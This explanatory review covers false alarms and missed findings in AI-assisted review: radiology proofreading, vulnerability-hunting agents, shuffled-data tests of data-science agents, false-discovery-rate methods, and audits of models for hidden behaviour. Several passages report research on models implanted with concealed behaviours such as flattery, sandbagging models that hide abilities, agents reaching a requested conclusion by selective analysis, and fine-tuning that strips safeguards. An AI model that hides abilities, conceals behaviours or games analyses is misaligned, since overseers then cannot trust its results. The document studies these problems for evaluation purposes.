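A developer can let a model report freely and have a second check remove the false alarms, instead of choosing one threshold, but the check will sometimes remove real findings too. With the figures for an ordinary bug, removing a false alarm saves 15 minutes and removing a real finding loses 55 (the 60 it would have saved minus the 5 spent checking it). The second check is worthwhile only if it removes at least 3.7 false alarms for every real finding it loses.

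In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of proofreading 1,000 real radiology reports. The simplest gave each whole report to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a single prompt to find errors and rule out false alarms. The two-pass design added a first step in which a much cheaper model extracted the findings and impression, leaving out headers and technical notes. The three-pass design kept this step but split o3's work into two prompts, one to list possible errors and another to re-examine them.

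| Design | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Two passes | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Three passes | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

One report's chest section described the great vessels as normal, and its abdomen section described a major vein as compressed. The one-pass and two-pass designs flagged these statements as a contradiction, although they concerned different parts of the body. The three-pass design did not flag them.

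The extra passes made the system cheaper because the expensive model had less text to process, but the few dollars saved on computing are small compared with the cost of radiologists' time. If a radiologist takes one minute to review each flagged report, she spends about 16 minutes per real error found with the one-pass design and just over 6 with the three-pass design. Kim and colleagues estimate the total saving at $497 per 1,000 reports.

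They acknowledge that the remaining false alarms may take longer to check. In a sample of 30 from the three-pass design, the model objected to clinically equivalent wording in 16 and claimed a discrepancy without enough support in 13. Dismissing these takes more medical judgment than noticing that the model has misread a header.

The better precision also depended on a strong model. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, the three-pass design's precision fell to 8.1%, hardly better than the two-pass design with o3. The extraction step didn't always help. On one collection of already tidy reports, adding it raised false alarms from 22 to 41.

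Each additional pass kept every real error that the simpler designs had found. But doctors reviewed only the flagged reports, so recall is unknown. If o3 listed a real error and then rejected it, the error would have gone unnoticed unless another design had flagged the same report. Kim and colleagues had also restricted the sample to reports that the hospital database listed as free of errors, so the hospital's doctors had missed or left unmarked all 14 errors.

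### An agent that tries to disprove findings

Cloudflare uses a different agent for its second check. In its search for vulnerabilities, one agent first maps the codebase and lists narrow tasks. About fifty "hunters" then work at the same time, each looking for one type of attack in one area. A hunter can compile and run code to demonstrate a suspected bug.

A validating agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It has a different prompt, runs on a different model and cannot report findings of its own. This last restriction makes sense, because an agent that could add findings would be looking for bugs again, and nothing would check the ones it added. Cloudflare found that having one agent try to disprove another's findings worked much better than telling one agent to be careful.

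Further stages merge duplicate findings and trace whether an attacker's input can reach the bug from outside the system. Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. A flaw in a shared library may be harmless in one program and dangerous in another, so a separate tracing agent examines each program that uses the library. Asking first whether the code is faulty and then whether anyone can exploit it gave better answers than asking both at once.

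Cloudflare says that the validating agent removes "a meaningful fraction of the noise", but gives no figures for the false alarms removed or the real bugs lost. The agent probably does discard some real bugs. Shahriar and colleagues found that an opening sentence about avoiding needless delays made models miss many more vulnerabilities, and an instruction to disprove a finding also makes models more likely to miss them. The tracing agents can also discard a real bug if they overlook a route by which an attacker could reach it.

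### Running the proposed fix

Running code gives a second check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Jin and Chen's filter, which compares a rejected program with the model's proposed fix, uses both the benchmark's tests and additional ones that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. It follows these rules:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the additional tests | Overturns the rejection |
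| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the model judge again, up to twice |

If the last case remains unresolved, the original rejection stands.

Unlike ordinary testing, comparing the original program with the model's fixed version doesn't require anyone to know the right output. If a model reports that "<" should be "≤" and its fix behaves exactly like the original on every input tried, the reported bug has no visible effect. But the inputs tried may not include one that would reveal the bug. The filter will also overturn a correct rejection if the model's fix breaks the program and the tests miss the original bug.

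Jin and Chen found that the filter more than halved the average rate of false alarms on all three benchmarks, while the share of buggy programs that a model accepted never rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. The largest rise was on QuixBugs, where four of the five models each accepted one more of the 40 buggy programs. Jin and Chen attribute this rise to the benchmark's shallow tests. These losses are small compared with the drop in false alarms, at least where good tests already exist.

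### What filters throw away

A filter that discards a finding is in effect reporting "no findings" for one suspected problem, and like any such report, it can miss a real problem. Most developers measure how many false alarms a filter removes. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) also measured how many real vulnerabilities were removed by filtering.

Xiong and Zhang ran four static analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs of which about half contain a planted vulnerability. At least one analyser flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best filter for removing these false alarms was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, which could open other files and do calculations before deciding whether an alert was real. It reduced the share of harmless programs flagged to 6.3%. But when they ran it on the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 (about 22%)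 as false alarms.

The filter removed roughly 3.9 false alarms for each vulnerability it lost, barely above the 3.7 needed to break even if a missed vulnerability did only as much harm as an ordinary bug. A missed vulnerability usually does far more harm than an hour of lost work. But real vulnerabilities are much rarer in most codebases than in this benchmark, so the same filter would remove more false alarms there for each one it lost.

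The average hides enormous differences between types of vulnerability:

| Type of vulnerability | Share of real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database query) | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookies sent without protection | 50.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

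For an injection attack, the agent can trace the attacker's input through the program and see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. With weak cryptography there is no such input to trace, so the agent has to know that an algorithm is weak and decide whether that matters in this program. It often dismissed these alerts as mere advice about good practice. A developer could reasonably use this filter for injection alerts and send every cryptography alert to a person.

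The choice of model also affects which alerts are dismissed. Xiong and Zhang tested several models on 50 alerts from real Java projects. In one agent framework, GPT-5 identified 93.3% of the false alarms but also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat, in the same framework, dismissed no real vulnerabilities but identified only 38.7% of the false alarms. The sample is small, and one of the researchers labelled most of it himself. Still, choosing between these two models only by the number of false alarms removed would favour GPT-5, despite the real vulnerabilities it dismissed. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting such agents suppress warnings automatically.

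*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why discarding a warning is harder than confirming one. A model can confirm a bug by finding one way of running the program that triggers it, but to discard the warning it has to rule out every way. The paper describes a bug in an Android audio driver that an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked. The code writes to a list with 16 places, and the write looks safe because the code first checks that a number is no greater than 16. But a very large negative number also passes that check, and becomes 17 when the program copies it into a smaller type of variable.

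The EVIDENT system has a language model write a small C program that sets up the conditions around the suspicious line. A conventional analyser, not the model, then works out whether the error can occur there. EVIDENT drops the warning only if the analyser rules the error out and the program passes a series of checks. If anything remains unresolved, it keeps the warning.

The checks are needed because the model can build its mistake into the small program. In the audio driver, it might assume that the number is always between 0 and 16, and the analyser would then correctly report that the small program is safe. EVIDENT therefore makes the analyser consider every value the variable's type allows. It also checks that the small program includes the steps by which the suspicious value reached the dangerous line. These checks catch common mistakes but don't prove that the small program preserves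 every way of triggering the bug.

Li and colleagues tried EVIDENT on 200 real warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. Filters that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but lost 11 to 18 of the bugs. Compared with EVIDENT, that works out to at most two extra false alarms removed for each bug lost, well below the 3.7 needed even for an ordinary bug. Because EVIDENT is more cautious, people still have to check the other 58 false alarms.

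## How do you test whether a model stays silent when there is nothing to find?

Xiong and Zhang could count the real findings their filter threw away because they knew which programs were vulnerable. To measure false alarms, the tester instead gives the model material that contains no real problem or pattern and counts the findings it reports.

It is hard to be sure that the material is clean. Some of Dong's supposedly faultless reports contained faults, and so may the correct programs that Jin and Chen paired with buggy ones and the clean radiology reports that researchers used for training.

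With tables of data, nobody has to judge whether there is something to find, because a program can remove any real relationship between columns by shuffling them. Suppose a table lists 400 schools, with the student-teacher ratio in one column and the average test score in another. The program shuffles each column separately. Each column keeps the same numbers, but a row now combines one school's ratio with another school's score, so any relationship that remains is due to chance.

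### Agents that find patterns in shuffled data

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski et al., 2026) shuffled 11 real datasets in this way. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, analysed each real dataset 100 times and shuffled versions 100 times, answering each time on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied the runs in ways that should not sway a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or opening the question with a claim that the answer was yes.

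On average, the agent passed, with a mean score on shuffled data between 7 and 32 for every dataset. Its instructions to answer no when it lacked evidence of a relationship probably helped.

Some runs on shuffled data still produced a confident yes. Rewolinski and colleagues don't report what share did, but the means and standard deviations limit how large it could be. On the soccer question, the null scores had a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so at most four of the 100 runs can have scored above 50. On a question about how children learn from others, the mean was 32 and the standard deviation 20, so up to about half could have scored above 50.

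One question was whether having children makes people less likely to have affairs. In the shuffled data, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair in the past year, against 24.7% of people with children. The agent tested the difference and got a p-value of 0.78, which means that if there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost four times in five. After the agent adjusted for age, religiousness and other factors, the p-value was 0.87. It still concluded that parents have fewer affairs, and answered 80 out of 100. It seems to have read the high p-values as strong evidence of a relationship, when they indicate little evidence of one.

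In other runs, the agent tried several analyses and trusted the most significant result. The shuffled data on children's learning covered 629 children at eight sites. The agent looked at two outcomes, whether a child copied anyone and whether a child who copied someone copied the majority. Age made no difference to either outcome, and the sites did not differ on the first. Several sites differed on the second, with a lowest p-value of about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. If it compared seven sites with the eighth on each outcome, it had looked at 14 p-values for sites and two for age. At least one of 16 independent p-values would be that low by chance about 9% of the time.

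Rewolinski and colleagues found that misread significance and this kind of shopping among analyses explained the vast majority of yes answers on null data.

An agent can also reach a desired answer without misreading anything. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. Both succeeded, the first with a p-value of 0.0006 and the second with 0.855. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's margin of error was wide enough to include the first agent's estimate.

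Null runs can also help researchers decide whether to trust an answer on real data. Rewolinski and colleagues trust a yes only if the average score on the real data is reliably above 50 and the real scores overlap little with the null ones. Five datasets met both conditions and five met neither. On the remaining dataset, about class sizes and school performance, the agent averaged 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, but the scores overlapped too much. At most a tenth of the null runs can have scored above 50, so the overlap probably comes more from low scores on the real data than from high scores on the shuffled data.

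A user who runs the agent once would see none of this, and a single run could have produced a yes on any of the 11 datasets. Having another agent read the analysis hardly helps. The second agent estimated how often a repeat would score higher, but on null data its estimates were almost unrelated to how often repeats actually did.

Shuffling every column may make the test too easy. A shuffled table can contain a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years, and a model that notices such implausible rows could answer no without weighing the evidence. Shuffling only the outcome column would keep the rest of each row realistic.

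### The arithmetic of many looks

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive on 5% of clean comparisons. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, all of them come out negative only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so it has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. With 100 tests, that chance is over 99%. Even an agent that understands p-values perfectly would fail to give a null report on almost two thirds of clean datasets if it checked 20 columns and reported every significant result.

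The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false discovery falls to just under 5%. But tests this strict also miss many real patterns.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict target, the false discovery rate. For any one report, the false discovery proportion is the number of false findings divided by the total number of findings, or zero if the report is empty. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many repetitions. It is close to one minus precision, except that an empty report counts as having no errors.

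On pure noise, every finding is false, so the proportion of false findings is 1 for any report with a finding and 0 for a null report. The false discovery rate is then the chance of reporting anything. A procedure that keeps the rate at or below 10% must give a null report on at least 90% of pure-noise datasets.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is

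rank × target rate ÷ number of tests.

It finds the largest p-value that is within the limit for its rank, and reports that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value. With ten tests and a target of 10%, the limit is 0.01 for the smallest p-value, 0.02 for the second smallest, 0.03 for the third, and so on. The table shows the five smallest p-values from each of two imaginary datasets. The other five in each dataset are all above 0.3.

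| Rank | Limit | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

In dataset A, no p-value is within its limit, so the correct output is "no findings". Without the correction, an agent would have reported two patterns at the 5% level. In dataset B, the third p-value is within its limit, so the procedure reports the top three patterns, even though the first one's p-value is above its own limit. Three p-values that low out of ten are hard to explain by chance.

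The procedure works only if the agent declares every test it ran. Suppose it analyses dataset A, discards the seven least promising results and submits the other three. With three tests, the limits are 0.033, 0.067 and 0.1, and all three patterns pass. A developer should take the number of tests from a log of what the agent ran, since the agent's summary may leave some out.

An earlier system, *CriticAL* (2024), used a statistical test to filter criticisms of scientific models. A language model proposes a way in which a scientific model's predictions might differ from the data, and writes code to measure the difference. The system keeps the criticism only if the measured difference is larger than the scientific model's own random variation would produce.

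### Checking error patterns against decoys

Patterns in a language model's mistakes can also arise by chance. A model may fail more often on long questions because it handles length poorly, or because the long questions in the test happened to be hard for other reasons. The more properties an auditor checks, the larger the biggest difference due to chance will be.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a procedure called JANUS to separate the two explanations. The auditor first lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "is long", and splits the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. On the discovery half, JANUS compares the model's error rate on questions with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions without moving the errors. The shuffled labels no longer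 describe the questions, so any difference in error rate between a decoy's "yes" and "no" groups is due to chance.

JANUS uses the decoys to choose how large a difference must be to count. At each possible threshold, it estimates the share of false findings as

(number of properties ÷ number of decoys) × decoys that pass ÷ properties that pass.

Suppose an auditor tests 10 properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Eight in 200 decoys is equivalent to 0.4 in 10 properties, which is about 7% of the six that reached the threshold. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this figure at 10% or less, so these six would go forward.

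Each surviving property must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout questions. This catches patterns that looked strong only because the auditor picked the strongest. In one analysis, the model's error rate on questions with many names and similar phrases was 36 points lower than on the others in the discovery half, but only 5 points lower in the holdout half.

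The researchers applied JANUS to answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test they built, some of the 160 questions required a longer chain of lookups across tables, and the model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the long chain. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS reported no findings. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found such groups in both samples, including one in LongBench v2 where the model was wrong 93% of the time.

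Nobody knows which patterns in the public benchmarks are real, so these null reports could be mistaken. To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times but left each question's properties unchanged, which preserved any overlap between properties. Any pattern reported in the shuffled versions is therefore a false alarm. The table shows how often each method reported at least one.

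| Question set | Properties | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup questions | 10 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The holdout check removed most of the false alarms under both methods. JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If all 141 are noise, there is roughly a 29% chance that the largest difference belongs to a property rather than a decoy. No decoy then matches that difference, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property goes forward. With 1,000 decoys, the false-alarm rate after the holdout check fell from 8.4% to 3.7% in a paired comparison.

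Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% target confirmed the same six patterns on the lookup questions and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better. The older method looks safer for simple yes-or-no properties.

This restraint also makes JANUS miss real patterns. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in each. When the pattern changed the error rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of audits. A pattern had to change the error rate by about 37 points to be confirmed 80% of the time, or 47 points in the LongBench v2 configuration. In that configuration, JANUS confirmed a 15-point pattern 3.8% of the time, less often than it reported something in pure noise. Both a finding and a null report from an audit that small would be weak evidence.

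Adding more questions to the audit would help only up to a point. The measured holdout difference must be at least 10 points, so a real difference of exactly 10 points would pass about half the time however large the audit, and a smaller real difference would almost never pass a very large audit.

### Searching for behaviours with a limit on false discoveries

JANUS starts from a fixed list of properties, but an agent that studies another model usually invents new hypotheses as it goes. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) define this task formally in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. A discovery algorithm receives a target model, a family of hypotheses and a budget of queries, and returns the hypotheses for which it rejects the "null" version. A null hypothesis might be that at most 20% of the model's summaries of a famous novel exceed 100 words. Rejecting it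 means reporting that more than 20% do, so one long summary would not be enough evidence.

The researchers at Google DeepMind had language models search for such patterns in text and image models, for instance dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. To check each reported behaviour, they queried the target model another 100 times. Searches that relied on the agent's judgment instead of a statistical test mostly had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. The table shows averages for some of the methods on the text tasks.

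| Method | Behaviours reported | Confirmed on re-testing | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 7.50 | 1.04 | 93% |
| Agent that keeps a research log | 7.50 | 4.01 | 27% |
| The same agent with a statistical filter | 3.20 | 3.03 | 2% |
| DISCO | 7.41 | 7.11 | Under 1% |

Four of the five unfiltered methods reported exactly 7.50 behaviours on average, however many were real, probably because they listed as many as they were allowed. With the filter, asking the target about itself produced only 0.64 reported behaviours on average, so this method must often have reported none.

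The filter uses half the queries to run fresh tests of what the agent proposed. It measures evidence with e-values, which work like winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with $1, and if the null hypothesis is true, the expected winnings never exceed $1. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive bets can be multiplied together, and the resulting procedure works even when the hypotheses overlap.

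The e-value a hypothesis needs depends on how many hypotheses the search was allowed to test. With an allowance of 50 and a target rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 500, while five discoveries need 100 each. These thresholds stay the same even if the agent tests only ten hypotheses. Partly for this reason, the filter removed an average of 36% of the unfiltered methods' true discoveries.

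DISCO, the new method, sets its threshold for evidence by the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. For ten hypotheses, the requirements above would fall to about 100 and 20. An agent that sees a lucky result could cheat by stopping early to keep that number low. To prevent this, the basic form of DISCO hides the target's outputs from the agent that picks the next hypothesis and shows it only a coarse grade of the evidence so far. It also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds, or once the evidence is strong enough. Madras and colleagues prove that these restrictions keep the false discovery rate within a calculable limit.

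The guarantee covers whether a pattern exists under the prompts used in the search. It doesn't show that the pattern will appear under other prompts or that it matters.

### Accusing models that have nothing to hide

Audits of AI models for hidden or dangerous behaviour also need clean controls, which are models with nothing to find, but some of the best-known tests lack them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, so none can serve as a clean control. Training has also made most of them less likely to admit their behaviour.

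The investigating agent's instructions state that the researchers have inserted a misaligned behaviour, and it receives repeated reminders that "there IS a specific quirk". The agent submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so a successful investigation can contain nine false accusations. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, but neither figure measures how the agent would treat a model with no inserted behaviour.

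In a side analysis, the researchers had a language model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. It found one real behaviour, caused by an error in the training data, in which some models wrote the user's next message as well as their own. The other flagged behaviours appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 attempts to reproduce them. Most of these flags probably described a single odd response.

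A control would be easy to add. The 56 models are modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so an experimenter could include the unmodified model under the same name and tell the agent that there may be nothing to find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign, and a team of human auditors had to say which were which. In a practice round with simple models, the auditors accused none of the benign ones. In the first phase of the main round, after up to 160 hours of work, they accused all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers.

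However, the opposing team had trained distracting habits into the benign models, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. An auditor who wrote "this model uses strange double negatives" would have reported a true finding. The mistake was to conclude from such a habit that the model was not benign. Three models and one team of auditors are also too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

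An automated auditor can repeat the test many more times. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a customer had fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards. The agent could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and it scored each case's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers point out that false positives matter in this task, unlike in the earlier auditing game that inspired it, where the model was always misaligned. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious models and five benign ones.

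With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false positive rate of 1%, or one of the 100 benign audits. When the researchers allowed no false positives, the detection rate fell to 6.2%, or about 10 of 160 audits instead of 90. A single high score for a benign model caused nearly all of that drop, so the detection rate at 1% false positives is fragile, especially as the 100 benign audits covered only five models. Some of the high scores for benign models may also have been justified, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

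Even if the 1% false positive rate holds up, the auditor would flag about 18 innocent jobs for each malicious one it caught if one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, a precision of about 5%. Testing whether the auditor could do better would take thousands of clean controls, because 100 audits are too few to measure a rate well below 1%.

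## Can a model describe a pattern without judging it?

The auditors who accused benign models of sandbagging noticed real oddities, such as overused double negatives, but misinterpreted them. One precaution would be to have a reviewing model report only facts, then apply a fixed rule to those facts to reach a verdict. Under a dress code that bans short skirts, for example, the model would report only whether a skirt is short. However, an experiment on how people apply such rules suggests that this method would produce harsher verdicts than people would give.

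### Facts and violations

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple rules: a dress code for offices and schools, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each rule, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had online workers label them in one of two ways.

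Some workers never saw the rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker answered yes to any of them. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty workers labelled each item in each way.

People found fewer violations when they judged a rule directly than other people's descriptions of the same items implied. The two rates should match, so if half of the people who look at a photograph call the skirt short, half should also say that it breaks a rule against short skirts. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers who judged the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often, so asking for a verdict seems to have changed what they reported seeing.

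Part of the gap could come from asking three questions instead of one. Someone who clicks "yes" by mistake 5% of the time would produce a false violation on about 14% of harmless items with three questions, compared with 5% with one. But such slips would matter most on clear-cut items, and the two methods disagreed more often on disputed ones. They gave significantly different results for 63.3% of the meals whose features people disagreed about, compared with 37.8% of all the meals.

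Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told another group of workers what the features were for, such as checking that meals were "healthy and wholesome", and these workers' labels still differed significantly from direct judgments of the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule has been broken. Wrongly deciding that a dog breaks a rule could make someone lose their home, which is a more serious mistake than wrongly calling the dog large. A person who is 60% sure that a dog is large might therefore answer yes to "Is it large?" and no to "Does it break the rule?" without contradicting themselves.

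Models trained on the two kinds of label reproduced the difference. Compared with people's direct judgments, the models trained on features were less accurate and reported too many violations under all four rules. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

A developer therefore can't convert factual labels into verdicts mechanically. Even with a rule like "If the skirt is short, reject the outfit," somebody has to decide how sure to be that the skirt is short, and people require more certainty when an accusation follows. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend training on direct judgments when a model will be used to make judgments. Factual labels are suitable for a reviewing model that leaves the verdict to a person, provided that the finding keeps its uncertainty. For example, reporting "Eleven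 of 20 people called this skirt short" instead of "short skirt: yes" lets the reader give the benefit of the doubt.

It may also be wise to collect findings and verdicts separately. Asking workers for the features before the verdict rather than after it made no significant difference to their verdicts. If models behave similarly, telling a model to list its findings first will not be enough to keep them separate from its verdict.

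### What is likely and what should happen

A more direct test asks a model to describe and to judge the same case. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) does this with 697 scenarios, called the Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. One belongs to a historically favoured group and the other to a group that has faced discrimination. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation.

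Each model answered every scenario twice, once about who was likely to get the better outcome and once about who should. Another model then classified each answer as equal treatment or as favouring one of the two people. It agreed with a human annotator on 98.8% of a sample. The separation score is

share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely".

A model scores +1 if it always predicts unequal treatment and always recommends equal treatment, and 0 if it gives the same kind of answer to both questions. The table shows how the score works for two models in two fields.

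| Model and field | Equal when asked who should | Equal when asked who is likely | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, customer service | 100% | 17% | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hiring | 41% | 26% | +0.15 |
| GPT-5.5, customer service | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5, hiring | 56% | 100% | −0.44 |

Averaged over the six fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Its score was negative because the "should" question in hiring and housing ended with an instruction that the model must select one candidate, which GPT-5.5 often followed. Without that instruction, its average was +0.02. Outside housing, it almost never predicted unequal treatment.

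If GPT-5.5's equal predictions reflect a belief that people ought to be treated equally, a judgment has replaced the description, which is the reverse of turning an observation into a verdict. A reviewer with this habit might fail to report that a lender's records show different approval rates for similar applicants. But as Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge, equal predictions could also be reasonable caution, because a scenario with two identical candidates contains little evidence about what a particular employer will do.

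A high score doesn't show that a model describes the world accurately, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. In education, most of Claude Opus 4.6's predictions of unequal outcomes had the person from the disadvantaged group doing better, contrary to the disparities the benchmark is based on. Those predictions raised its score as much as predictions in the other direction would have.

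The score also depends on wording. In a smaller test with simplified prompts, removing the word "likely" lowered GPT-OSS 120B's average from 0.51 to 0.06. Removing "should" hardly changed any model's average, because the prompt also included a statement that the model was the sole decision maker. Anyone who wants a description evidently has to ask for one explicitly.

Equal treatment is a contested standard too. Some people think an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates should favour the one from the disadvantaged group. Bhargava and colleagues argue that their score still makes sense on that view because it doesn't depend on which candidate the model favours, but this is only partly true. For one technician's job, Claude Opus 4.6 cited documented discrimination to predict that the employer would pick the candidate from the favoured group, then recommended the other candidate.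 It distinguished sharply between describing and deciding, yet the scenario adds nothing to its score because neither answer was neutral between the candidates.

The models' choices between candidates don't always reflect a moral view either. Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order of the candidates and found that, in scenarios that forced a choice, all six models favoured whoever came first. A model that has to give a verdict on two identical cases will apparently base it on something, such as their order.

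### Where the lean toward norms comes from

Post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a helpful assistant, may be one reason models mix judgments into their descriptions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in repeated games, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation or to buy from a seller who might be lying.

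The base model's predictions were closer to what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Explicitly telling both models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones, whose predictions were closer in only 3 of 108 comparisons with that prompt.

The result reversed in single-round games and in choices between simple lotteries, where people's behaviour is closer to what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions toward how people ought to act, which makes the predictions more accurate when people act that way and less accurate when they bluff or retaliate. That conclusion would fit GPT-5.5's equal predictions, although the researchers studied games, not reviews.

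An earlier study, *Exploring Value Biases*, is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of various things, such as hours of television a day, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, this first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal. But it was between 2 and 6 in 32 categories, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. In 30 categories the ideal was below the average, often at zero, so a model that always answers "about three" will usually be on the ideal side.

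Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a hobby called "glubbing." They gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, each with a grade, and told it either that more glubbing was healthy or that it was harmful. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4's answer shifted toward the hours with better grades. When they asked for the average, it answered accurately in both cases. So asking for a defined quantity may keep the model's values out of a description better than asking for an impression.

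### Internal judgment and stated verdict

A model's verdict can also change when its assessment has not. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a response was safe. They then reworded the questions, for example from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

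They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity just before it answered the ordinary question. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive case, such as a correct answer, above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. For correctness, the classifier scored 0.815 with the ordinary question and 0.650 with the negated one.

To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues compared the model's activity on the same item under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which seem to carry information about how the model must express its answer. The researchers removed these directions from the classifier and tested it again on the negated questions.

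| Judgment | Original classifier | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does the statement follow? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

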